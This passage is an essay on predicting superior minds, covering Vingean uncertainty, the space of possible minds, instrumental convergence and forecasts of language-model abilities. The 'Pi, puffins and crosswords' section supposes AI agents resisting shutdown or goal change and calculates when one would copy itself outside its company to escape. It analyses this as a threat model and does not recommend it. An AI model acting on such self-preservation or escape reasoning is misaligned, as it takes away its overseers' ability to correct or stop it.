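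The argument fails in a game simple enough for people to have solved. A careful child can play noughts and crosses as well as any possible mind, and the best play by both sides always leads to a draw. She may not know whether her opponent will start in a corner or in the centre, because both are good enough to draw, but no opponent, however intelligent, can beat her if she plays correctly.

### Predicting the result

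Spectators who have no idea what the better player will do next can still predict who will win. Chess players have a formula for this, based on the rating system of the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, her expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a 400-point advantage, the exponent is −1, and the result is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With 800 points, the exponent is −2, and the result is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

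| Advantage in rating points | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A player with an expected score of 0.91 might win 91 games in 100 and lose 9, or win 82 and draw 18. As the rating gap widens, a weaker player usually finds it harder to predict the stronger player's moves but can be more confident of the result. A spectator who barely knows the rules can use the formula as well as a grandmaster can.

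A formula can predict the result of a chess match from the players' ratings, but those ratings come from past games. In February 1996, Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2, as a reader notes under Arbital's *Deep Blue*, and IBM then improved the machine. Before the rematch, nobody had a long record of the new version's results against strong players. People could have used the formula to predict how a much stronger player would do, but not to determine whether Deep Blue had become one. People who predict that a future mind will get whatever it wants face the same difficulty, because they are assuming the kind of superiority that chess ratings measure.

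In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses chess to ask what it means to believe in someone's intelligence. He imagines Kasparov playing Mr. G, a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the difference between them. In any position, his best guess is that either man would make the move that looks best to Yudkowsky, so he would predict the same move for both. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he expects the game to end in a position that Kasparov has won.

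Vingean uncertainty is now the term for being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while being fairly sure of the result they will bring about. The name is slightly odd, because Vinge emphasised how little we could know. Arbital explicitly rejects the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

The same article uses a thought experiment to show how this state differs from ordinary ignorance. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. Someone with no idea which one Deep Blue will choose can give each a probability of 5%, and can assign probabilities to the moves in every later position in the same way. A hypothetical program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using these probabilities. On any given turn, the person has the same expectations about which move each program will make. Yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

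He also interprets the two programs' surprising moves differently. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he suspects the move is stronger than any he considered, and he expects to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, he assumes it is a blunder. A perfect reasoner who gave both programs' moves the same probabilities would expect the same results from both, because it would work out every possible game and how likely each one was. People can't do that calculation, so they learn something from knowing the purpose behind the moves that they can't get from their probabilities for individual moves.

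People also predict the results of things too complicated for any one person to understand. Damien Sullivan, who took part in the discussion with Finney and colleagues, had heard that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747. He thought companies were already superintelligences of a kind, because they produce things that no single mind can understand. Passengers can still predict that a flight to Lisbon will almost certainly land in Lisbon. But companies are an easy case, because they consist of people with familiar motives, and passengers can draw on decades of past flights.

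### Methods the weaker mind would not recognise

A chess player can see every move a stronger opponent makes and knows every rule that determines what can happen next. In other cases, a weaker mind might see a stronger one's method and not recognise it as a method.

LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability*, originally from Arbital, describes someone from the tenth century trying to guess how a person in the twentieth century might cool a house. She understands the problem and has some sensible ideas, such as building the house somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but she doesn't think of an air conditioner. Even if she happened to draw an exact blueprint of one, she would not expect it to cool anything.

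An air conditioner pumps a fluid around a loop of pipe. A compressor squeezes the fluid while it is a gas, which makes it hot. The hot gas gives off heat outdoors and turns into a liquid. When the pressure drops, the liquid evaporates and becomes cold enough to absorb heat from the room. Nobody in the tenth century knew how pressure and temperature are related, so the drawing would have looked like a pointless arrangement of tubes.

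This is worse than failing to foresee a chess move. A player who lists every legal move has included the winning one, even if he doesn't know which it is. The woman could write a very long list of ways to cool a house and still omit the one people will use, and she would cross it off if somebody added it. If a stronger mind asked her to approve such a plan, she could not judge it by reading it. She would have to test it, learn the science behind it or trust the planner.

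But the example concerns a gap in knowledge, not in intelligence. People in the tenth century had brains like ours, and a teacher with a bicycle pump could have explained to them why compressing a gas heats it. They could also have felt the cold air once the machine was running, but Conitzer's ants could never learn what an anteater farm is. So the air conditioner example shows only that people may be unable to recognise a method in advance, not that they would remain unable to however much they learned.

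The woman might still have reasonably guessed that many people in the twentieth century would live in cool houses, if she knew that they disliked hot rooms and were very good at making things. But she could not have predicted the side effects. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* makes this point about a superintelligence with harmful aims, whose success we might foresee without foreseeing the other effects of its actions. Many air conditioners in the twentieth century contained gases that damage the ozone layer, and the engineers who introduced such gases around 1930 didn't foresee the damage either.

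### What outcome prediction needs

Chess makes predicting outcomes look easier than it usually is. The players' goal is known, the rules define success, nothing off the board counts, and skill reliably leads to victory. Without these conditions, we can predict much less from knowing that one mind is superior to another.

According to Arbital, a novice can't imagine everything a powerful chess program might do on the board, but he knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. He knows this from how people have connected the program to the world, which requires no skill at chess. A human opponent could knock over the pieces, bribe the arbiter or persuade the novice to resign. The novice might still be right to predict that such an opponent would win, but he would know much less about what the win would involve. *What is Vinge's principle?* gives geopolitics as an example of a domain where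 known rules don't absolutely limit what someone can achieve.

**A result that skill can secure.** In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. An error the size of an atom is then as large as the disks, so no intelligence can predict where the ball will go next. AI Impacts, a research group, concludes more generally that chaos can make reliable prediction impossible at any level of intelligence, although other things, such as the statistics of the motion, may still be predictable. We should therefore not expect a superior mind to succeed at everything it tries. It might reach its goal another way, such as by tilting the pinball machine, but only if the domain isn't tightly bounded. It may also face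 an equally capable rival with the opposite goal, and then knowing what both want doesn't tell us which will win.

Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure whether it had been reached. He conceded that the physicist Michael Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable. But Vinge was right to limit his prediction to measurable goals, because predicting that a mind will get what it wants is specific only if we can say what success would look like. Checkmate meets this condition because it is easy to recognise. If a superior mind set out to make a city's people happy, the forecast that it would succeed would tell us little unless we knew how it measured happiness. It might give everyone a shorter working week, or it might only change how people answer questionnaires.

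**A known goal.** The Elo formula assumes that both chess players want to win. If a grandmaster's rating is 2,000 points above his six-year-old daughter's, the formula gives him an expected score of 0.99999 against her. But if he wants her to enjoy the game, he may well arrange to lose, and the greater his skill, the more surely he can bring about whichever result he prefers.

Deep Blue's programmers wrote the criterion it used to choose moves, so they knew it would try to win. An observer who doesn't know an agent's criterion can infer its goal from what its past actions have achieved, but this is risky because the same record may fit several goals. A professional who has won every game for years may love winning or only the prize money, and the difference might not show until someone offers him more than the prize to lose.

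Sometimes we can also recognise that a thing serves a goal without knowing what the goal is. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They might work out that certain cables carry electrical power very efficiently, and conclude that the machine's designers were highly intelligent, without knowing what the power was for. They could then predict that the machine would keep using energy efficiently, but not what it would use the energy for, unless its designers wanted something that nearly every intelligent agent wants.

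## Do all minds share features that can be predicted?

If nearly every mind wanted the same things or thought in the same ways, people could predict something about a mind they had never met. Whether any features are that common depends on what kinds of minds are possible. The philosopher Aaron Sloman named this range in the title of a 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*.

The space of possible minds is the set of all ways to build a mind, and human minds are a small part of it. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) includes in this space the animals that have lived on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. Sloman wrote, in a passage quoted by the science writer Philip Ball (2022), "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind." He expected many breaks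 of different kinds between things with minds and things without them, rather than a single dividing line or a smooth gradient.

In his later *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman proposes studying both the requirements that different minds must meet, which he calls their niches, and the designs that could meet them. An owl and a cat both have to catch mice at night. The owl can find them by comparing the sounds that reach its two ears, while the cat relies more on its eyes and whiskers. Someone who knew only the requirement could predict that each animal would have some way of locating a mouse in the dark, but not which way.

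### Two to the trillionth power chances to be wrong

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many. Giving a program one more telephone number to remember makes it a different program, and you can repeat this forever. People who agree with Searle that running a program isn't enough for understanding will reject the premise that every mind is software.

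In 2008, Yudkowsky used the number of possible minds to warn against generalising about them. Even if we consider only minds that can be fully specified in a trillion bits (125 gigabytes, less than many phones can store), there are 2 to the power of a trillion possible specifications, a number with about 301 billion digits. A claim that *all* these minds have some feature has that many chances to be false, and a claim that *at least one* has it has just as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky therefore advised against saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

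He also explained why people are tempted to anthropomorphize, which means assuming without evidence that another mind works or feels as a human one does. When they wonder what an AI would do, they imagine what they would do in its place.

The argument works well against claims that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be kind, or would get bored with a pointless task. Anyone who makes such a claim needs to explain why nobody could build a mind without that feature. But a claim can be true of infinitely many things. For example, every whole number that ends in 0 is divisible by 5. Similarly, if minds are software, then Turing's proof that no single method can predict what every program will do applies to all of them. A claim about all minds is safe when it follows from logic or physics, and the number of possible minds is a reason to distrust claims that have no such support.

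### Nobody draws minds at random

Forecasters want to know what the next mind will probably be like, and seldom need to know what all minds are like. To predict the next mind from a count of minds, they would also need a probability for each one.

Creationists sometimes count the possible sequences of a protein, note that hardly any of them work, and conclude that working proteins could not have arisen by chance. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this to arguments that count possible AIs. Even if the creationists' count is correct, their conclusion doesn't follow, because natural selection keeps helpful changes and builds on them rather than trying sequences at random.

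Training an artificial neural network isn't a random draw either. Suppose a network has to learn to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such sums, and its trainers train it on 1,000 of them until it gets those right. Every answer lies between 0 and 198, so there are 199⁹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer the other 9,000 sums, a number with more than 20,000 digits. Only one of these ways gets every sum right. If training picked one at random, no network would ever learn to add, but networks often correctly answer sums they have never seen.

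A forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox to show that "at random" means nothing until somebody says how the choosing works. Draw a circle, and inside it a triangle with three equal sides whose corners touch the circle. Now draw a chord, a straight line from one point on the circle to another, at random. How likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable answers:

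- 1/3, if you choose both ends of the chord at random. Put one end at a corner of the triangle. The chord is long enough only if its other end falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
- 1/2, if you choose a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is long enough if the point is less than halfway out from the centre.
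- 1/4, if you choose a random point inside the circle as the middle of the chord. The point must then fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

The choice of counting method matters even more for minds. If we count every specification separately, two minds that differ only by one remembered telephone number count as two, and such trivial variations may make up most of the total. Counting minds by what they want gives quite different proportions.

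In the comments on the post, a defender of counting replies that friendly minds would make up a tiny share under almost any method, unless the method had a preference for them built in. The post's author guesses that hardly any of the possible genomes for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, because most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet evolution has produced plenty of clever animals with legs. The author accepts that a count is some evidence, but thinks it is weaker evidence the further it is from how people train these systems.

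The defender is right that friendliness needs an explanation, but so does hostility. Animals have legs because legs help them survive, and anyone who expects a trained system to be friendly or hostile should be able to say what in its training would favor that trait. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, worries that some people are recommending policies to politicians based on unsound arguments in this area.

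In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggests that people can predict features of a mind from the pressures that shaped it. In his view, animals developed fear, a drive for self-preservation and a broad range of abilities because failing at any one task could kill them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by imitating human text. Their makers then train them to earn rewards on particular tasks, and keep the versions that users come back to. Karpathy concludes that they will flatter people and be good at some tasks but oddly bad at others. Users already knew about both problems when he wrote this in November 2025, so he was explaining them rather than predicting them. His method still has an advantage over counting, because people can apply it to a system before anyone builds it.

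### No single ladder

Minds would also be easier to predict if we could rank them all, because we might then infer what a mind can do from its rank. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, doubts that anyone can rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Zoologists have many measures for different kinds of thinking but no single measure that covers them all. He says a squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Squirrels also find nuts by smell, so he may be overestimating their memory, but they are clearly better than us at something and worse at most other things.

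Kelly infers that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that no single machine will be better than us at everything. He would probably be right about the machine if different abilities were unrelated. Suppose we compare two minds on ten abilities, and each mind is equally likely to be better at any one of them. The chance that one mind is better at all ten is only 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. But this calculation again assumes that minds are drawn at random. Real abilities often improve together, since more memory helps with both chess and translation, and engineers can work on a machine's weak points.

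Kelly replies that engineers can't optimise everything at once, which is why a Swiss army knife is worse at each job than a proper tool. That is true of designs with the same resources, but a well-equipped workshop is better than the knife at every job, so the two can be ranked. Having many dimensions to compare makes many rankings impossible, but not all of them.

We also need a way to measure minds along each dimension we add. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) maps possible minds on two axes, how human-like they are and their capacity for consciousness. To draw this map, we have to assume that we can rank minds on both axes, which is particularly doubtful for capacity for consciousness.

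The biologist Michael Levin, in *The Space Of Possible Minds*, questions sharp categories more than rankings. Every thinking adult developed from a single cell, and he sees no moment at which chemistry turned into a mind. He credits cells, organs and even networks of molecules with learning and solving problems. A 24-hour treatment, for example, can start a frog's cells regrowing a lost leg over a year and a half, without anybody directing the steps. Calling this intelligence stretches the word, but if we do, ranking becomes even harder, because it isn't clear what scale could compare a liver's control of the blood with a crow's way of getting food out of a tube.

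Levin nevertheless believes that all active agents perceive and act in pursuit of goals, can suffer damage, have unreliable parts and a limited view of the world, and want to know and understand that world. Most of this is hard to deny of any finite physical thing that pursues a goal. The desire to understand is more doubtful, because a liver regulates the blood and, as far as anyone can tell, has no such desire.

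### Minsky's argument from scarcity

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, tried to infer much more from the limits that all physical minds face. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argues that we will be able to talk to aliens if they are willing to cooperate, because they will think in similar ways to us. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and he thinks these limits force all of them to develop certain ideas. He describes his arguments as very weak.

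Kelly draws the opposite conclusion from the same scarcity. In theory, one universal computer can do whatever another can, but in practice time matters, and what a mind can do quickly depends on what it is made of. He therefore expects silicon minds to think unlike those made of living cells. Both men could be right, because different minds could do the same tasks through different operations, just as one shopkeeper keeps accounts with an abacus and another with a calculator.

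Minsky calls one half of his argument "economics". A creature that can notice 50 features of a scene, each present or absent, could face 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. If it treated each scene as an indivisible whole, it would never meet the same one twice, and its experience would be useless. Dividing scenes into objects lets it recognise yesterday's tiger under a different tree. Similarly, the idea of a goal helps it decide how to use its time, and the idea of a cause helps it work out which actions will make a difference. Minsky also expects intelligent aliens to break hard problems into easier ones, remember how they solved similar problems, plan before they fill in details, and know enough about themselves to look after their own welfare.

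Minsky calls the other half "sparseness". Some ideas have no near neighbours, so any mind that searches for something like them will find exactly the same idea. His evidence came partly from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow, in which they listed the simplest possible Turing machines in turn and observed what each did. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased the symbols on their tape, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. All the machines that did anything interesting counted in the same simple way, by repeatedly making a row of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky concluded that other ways of counting must be so much more complicated that a growing mind would come across this one first.

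Arithmetic also seems impossible to change only slightly. As a schoolboy, Minsky tried for days to invent numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus, and failed. He also asks what would happen if 139 and 145 were the same number. Their difference, 6, would have to equal 0, and 4 + 5 would be 3. Mathematicians use such systems, and a clock face works in much the same way with 12. But a shepherd couldn't use one to count his sheep, because six sheep would count as none.

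Readers who distrust counting arguments might object to this experiment too, but it specifies how the search proceeds, from the simplest machine to more complicated ones, and evolution does in some respects start with simple designs. However, what is simple depends on the system. Turing machines write symbols on a tape, so adding another symbol is about the easiest useful thing they can do, but it may not be the easiest for a network of neurons.

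The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon are clearly intelligent, yet they also manage without exact numbers and have no words for them. Minsky can reply that they could learn arithmetic, and that nobody could build a radio telescope without it. He meant the kind of intelligence that can solve problems like building spaceships. This restriction makes his conclusion more plausible, but the conclusion then applies to engineers rather than to minds in general.

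When an imaginary critic asks about aliens that have evolved far beyond us, he also concedes that his arguments may apply only to fairly early stages of evolution, when creatures are still concerned with survival and with controlling their surroundings. For later stages, he hopes only that they will still keep track of the space and time they use. His argument is therefore weakest for the minds that pessimists worry about most.

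### What aliens might have in common with animals

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum bases his predictions on natural selection instead of computation. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), he argues that complex life on other planets must also have evolved by natural selection, and that alien animals will therefore face familiar problems, such as finding food and getting along with their own kind. Convergent evolution on Earth gives this some support.

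Communication is a good example of a predictable feature. Animals that live together can often gain by signalling to each other, but a system of signals lasts only if animals benefit both from sending them and from responding. If most alarm calls were false, listeners that ignored them would do better than those that fled, and soon no animal would gain anything by calling. The same reasoning should apply to social animals on any planet, so we can expect that many of them will signal and that their signals will usually be reliable enough to be worth attending to. We can't predict from this whether they will use sound, light, smell or electricity, or what a particular alien will say. The reasoning also doesn't directly apply to designed minds.

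In *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*, Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022) think researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) tend to make two anthropomorphic assumptions, that aliens will want, plan, fight and explore as people do, and that they will build a technological civilisation. Szocik and Abylkasymova suggest that humans became intelligent to make up for being born without natural weapons or defences. An alien with a better body might solve the same problems without intelligence, or be intelligent for other purposes. It might not recognise our bridges and equations as the work of intelligent beings.

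SETI researchers have a partial defence. A radio telescope can detect only aliens that transmit, so anyone searching with one has to assume that some aliens build transmitters, but not that most do. The criticism is fairer when someone describes aliens in general as if they were all like those we might detect.

Szocik and Abylkasymova also go too far in the other direction. They consider it very likely that any aliens are completely different from humans, though they grant there are strong arguments for similar problem-solving mechanisms in every intelligence. Aliens could differ from us in every respect, but that possibility doesn't make it likely. In one of their own scenarios, aliens land on Earth, accidentally kill some people, and may go on to exploit the planet. These aliens do not recognise our intelligence, yet they travel and use resources, which several writers on AI expect of almost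 any capable agent.

### Three routes to a mind's goals

Knowing that a mind can count doesn't tell us what it wants. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom describes three ways in which we might predict the aims of a superintelligence:

- By its designers' competence. If they know how to give it a particular goal and make the goal last, we can expect it to pursue what they chose. This develops his suggestion of 1998 that we should ask who will build it and what they want.
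- By inheritance. If someone makes a digital mind by copying a human brain in detail, the copy may keep the motives of the original, at least until somebody modifies it.
- By convergent means. Even if we don't know its final goal, we may be able to predict some of the steps it will take, because the same steps are useful for many goals.

A mistake by the designers would mislead forecasters, and predicting a mind from the traits it inherits may be unreliable too. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that early superintelligent machines might be modelled on biological brains and keep biological goals such as survival and reproduction. But they could improve themselves until their makers would no longer recognise them. Language models are also hard to predict this way, because they learn from human writing but are not copies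 of any human brain, and it isn't obvious which human traits we should expect them to inherit.

The third route relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Steve Omohundro made an influential case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that an advanced AI would tend to protect itself, preserve its goals, improve itself and acquire resources unless its designers took steps to prevent this. Even a robot built only to play chess might resist being switched off, since it can't win games while off. By "drive" he meant a tendency that follows from pursuing a goal rationally, so the robot could resist without feeling fear.

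### Pi, puffins and crosswords

Suppose a company runs three AI agents. One calculates as many digits of pi as it can, another protects the puffins on a small island, and the third writes a crossword every day for as long as anyone wants one. Their goals are unrelated, but more money would help all three. The pi agent would buy computing time, the puffin agent would pay someone to keep rats away from the burrows, and the crossword agent would hire people to test its clues.

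The company now announces that it will switch off all three agents in five days. They will then no longer be able to calculate digits, work on crosswords or protect puffins, so each has a reason to prevent the switch-off. The agents also have a reason to stop the company from changing their goals. If the pi agent came to care about puffins instead, for example, it would calculate fewer digits.

A reason to do something can be outweighed, though. Suppose the pi agent could try to copy itself to a computer outside the company. If it succeeds, it will run for another 1,000 days. If it fails, the company will switch it off after one day. If its chance of success is *p*, it can expect this many days on average:

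1,000*p* + (1 − *p*)

This is more than the five days it gets by waiting only if *p* is greater than 4/999, or about 0.4%. An agent that cared only about digits would therefore try to escape if its chance of success were 1%, but would wait if it were 0.1%.

Small changes to the other cases also affect the prediction. If the company plans to replace the puffin agent with a better one, the puffins will be safer after the switch, so the agent has a reason to welcome being switched off. If the crossword agent had to set only one crossword, by tomorrow, nothing that happened in five days would affect its goal. Whether we should expect an agent to resist therefore depends on whether its goal extends past the switch-off, whether anyone else will carry on its work, and its chances of succeeding.

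### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis. He imagined a rational agent with randomly selected desires and asked whether rationality alone would make some choices more likely than others. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires, and prefer choices that keep more options open later.

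Simple examples show where the first and last of these come from. Suppose an agent can take one path that leads to a single outcome, or another that lets it choose later among three. If its desires are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will take the second path three times out of four.

Now suppose that it must choose between two certain outcomes and a lottery that gives it one of two others with equal probability, and that it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The lottery is worth the average of two such numbers, and averages are seldom very high or very low. The best of several options usually has a very high value, so the lottery is the best of the three less than a third of the time (7/24, or about 29%).

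But Gallow found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

The example of the two paths does not easily carry over to being switched off. An agent that is off has no more choices, but the world can still go on in many ways, and the agent may care which, as one that cares about puffins would. If we treat everything after the switch-off as a single outcome, staying on looks much better than if we count each later history separately. This is Bertrand's difficulty again, since the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

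A defender of instrumental convergence can object that Gallow starts from random desires, whereas people build machines to bring things about in the physical world. Most projects there need energy, materials and time, so resources may be useful for nearly all the goals that real agents have, even if they are not useful for most conceivable goals. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that convergence holds whatever an agent wants.

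In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but points out that we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. He expects the idea to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. The pi agent's calculations are consistent with this, because its decision changed when its chance of success rose.

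Even the claim that agents will preserve their goals is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent that gives up a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If the pi agent stopped caring about pi, it would not be neglecting anything it still wanted. But while it still cares, it can foresee that the change would result in fewer digits, and an agent built to maximise digits would count that as a loss.

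### Broad claims and specific ones

All physical minds have limited speed and memory, and if minds are software, none of them can work out what every program will do. We can use such limits to show that some feats are impossible even for a superintelligence. But we can't learn much about a particular mind from features it shares with every other mind, including a trilobite's, so anticipating it requires something more specific.

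A forecaster can make more specific predictions if she has reason to put the mind in a narrower class. If the mind solves new and difficult problems with scarce resources, she can expect it to divide problems into parts, learn from past attempts and keep some account of what it uses. If it builds radio telescopes, it almost certainly knows arithmetic. If it evolved among others of its kind, it probably communicates with them. If it plans ahead toward a goal with no end point, it will tend to keep its options open, and will gather resources or resist interference when the likely gain is worth the risk.

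All these predictions concern what a mind does. They don't cover how it does it, what it ultimately wants or what its experience is like. For example, one can predict that an owl and a cat will both find mice in the dark without knowing how either does it. To predict a mind's goals, a forecaster needs to know about its particular origins, such as who made it, what they made it from and what they rewarded.

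People can at least reason in this way about minds they have never met, which a trilobite could not do about any mind. This counts against premise 3, because the trilobite lacked this ability altogether, so the difference between it and us is not just a matter of distance. But the reasoning helps only if we can tell in advance which class a new mind will belong to.

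## How well have people predicted the AI systems built so far?

Large language models are the nearest thing we have to a test of whether people can anticipate an unfamiliar mind. Philosophers dispute whether these models have minds in the full sense, but the models solve problems and hold conversations, and we can now check predictions that researchers made about them. A company first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, then usually trains it further, for example to follow instructions. Other people can later change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on a small set of new examples.

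Predicting these AI models is easier than predicting aliens would be, because the models learn from human writing and researchers can question them as often as they like. Most of the models in the published studies were also weaker than human experts at many tasks.

### Training loss and particular abilities

The most accurate forecasts have been of a language model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it assigned probability *p* to the word that actually followed, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/10 gives a loss of 2.30. Developers average this loss over a huge number of words.

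In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the average loss falls along a smooth curve as trainers use larger networks, more text and more computation. OpenAI relied on such a curve when it trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Its researchers fitted this formula to a series of small models:

*L*(*C*) = *aCᵇ* + *c*

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the amount of computation. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant *c* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. The small models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

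Someone who knows a model's loss knows little about what it can do. Suppose one word in a million is the answer to a multiplication problem, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1/10 to 1. Its average loss falls by only 2.3 millionths, too little to notice on the loss curve.

Many tasks also require a long run of correct steps. If an answer has ten digits and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

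| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that improves steadily on single digits will seem to fail for a long time and then suddenly succeed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this kind of all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the reported abrupt jumps in ability. A forecaster who knows the model's accuracy on each step and the number of steps can predict the jump. She can count the digits in a sum, but she doesn't know how many steps it takes to find a flaw in an unfamiliar program, or how often the model will catch its own mistakes.

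OpenAI also had some success in predicting abilities. It forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong prediction for a task called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

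### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The panel included AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions). On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

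The miss is less dramatic than it sounds. The benchmark's problems change over time, so systems may score lower on later sets than GPT-5.2 did on the set for the third quarter of 2025. According to a reader's comment on the survey results, the hard set contained only 15 problems, which makes each one worth nearly 7 percentage points. When the question was asked, the four best models had solved only one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is four more than any of those models but only two more than they had solved together.

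The experts' error fits a pattern, though. In a September 2025 paper, the institute found that domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which tested mathematics, knowledge of many academic subjects and comprehension of long passages. One reason may be that scores on problems with many steps can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply, so people who extend recent results guess too low.

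Expertise doesn't seem to reliably make forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers predictions that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, though the two groups may have differed on AI alone. Forecasters also disagreed a lot with one another, which medians don't show. In the 2025 survey, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming benchmark by 2030. Some of them may turn out to be right, but nobody could tell at the time which forecasters to believe.

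### Errors that follow from next-word training

People have had more success in predicting the kinds of mistakes language models make. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from the pressures that shape a system, as Karpathy later did. Biologists use the same method. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and need to find them again, so we would expect them to have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored seeds. Experiments confirm this.

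A language model's main training task is to predict the next word of text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues inferred that its accuracy would depend on probability even in tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher. They made three predictions and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are equally complex. GPT-4 translated sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy, but managed only 23% with a rare version.
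- Models will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. GPT-4 could reverse a list of words 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence, and 53% of the time if it wasn't.
- Models will do better when the question is a likely piece of text, though this will matter less. GPT-4 put sentences into a simple cipher with 21% accuracy when they were probable and 11% when they were improbable.

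A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that was not exactly planned from the beginning, but with a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person bad at ciphers would probably produce gibberish or give up, whereas GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, as one would expect of a system that had learned above all to write plausible text.

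McCoy and colleagues predicted the direction of these effects but not their size. They chose tasks they expected the models to struggle with, because they needed errors to study. Their figures therefore show which conditions make errors more likely, but not how often the models made errors in ordinary use.

In 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained with rewards to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). The new model did much better, especially on rare versions of tasks, but the pattern remained. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well, but when every word began with *i*,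 it did substantially worse at reverse order, the rarer task. Even where its accuracy was the same, it sometimes produced much more hidden reasoning for the rare version of a task.

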